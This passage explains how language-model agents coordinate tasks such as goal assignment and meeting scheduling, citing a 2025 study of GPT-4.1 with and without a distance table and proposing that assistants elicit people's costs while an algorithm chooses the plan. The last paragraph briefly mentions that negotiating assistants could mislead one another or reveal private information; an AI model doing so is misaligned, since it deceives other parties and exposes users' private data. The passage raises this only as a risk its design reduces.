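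Models can help more when code does the calculations. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues, 2025), agents on a grid ranked the available goals, and a fixed rule settled conflicts. When GPT-4.1 was given a table of distances, the last agent arrived after 15.1 steps on average, compared with 13.9 for the best possible assignment and 17.9 for a nearest-goal rule. Without the table, the last agent took 17.7 steps, hardly better than with the nearest-goal rule.

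The main argument for free negotiation is that people often cannot state their preferences fully in advance. Ann may discover that 11 o'clock is impossible only when someone proposes it. Agents that converse can ask questions, explain a refusal or react to events missing from the cost tables, such as a cancelled train. AgentsNet and the guidance experiments showed weaknesses in negotiation, but their tasks had exact rules, so this flexibility had little chance to help.

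For meetings, a sensible compromise is to let the models talk to people and the algorithm choose the plan. Ann's assistant could draft her costs, then test them by asking whether she would rather have M1 at 11, or at 10 if that meant an early start for Cy. If Ann objects to the resulting plan, the assistant changes the cost table and the algorithm runs again. The assistants do not have to negotiate with each other, so they have fewer chances to mislead one another or reveal private information. Free negotiation makes more sense when nobody can write down even a rough objective, but then there is no total cost to check, and the people affected have to judge the plan themselves.
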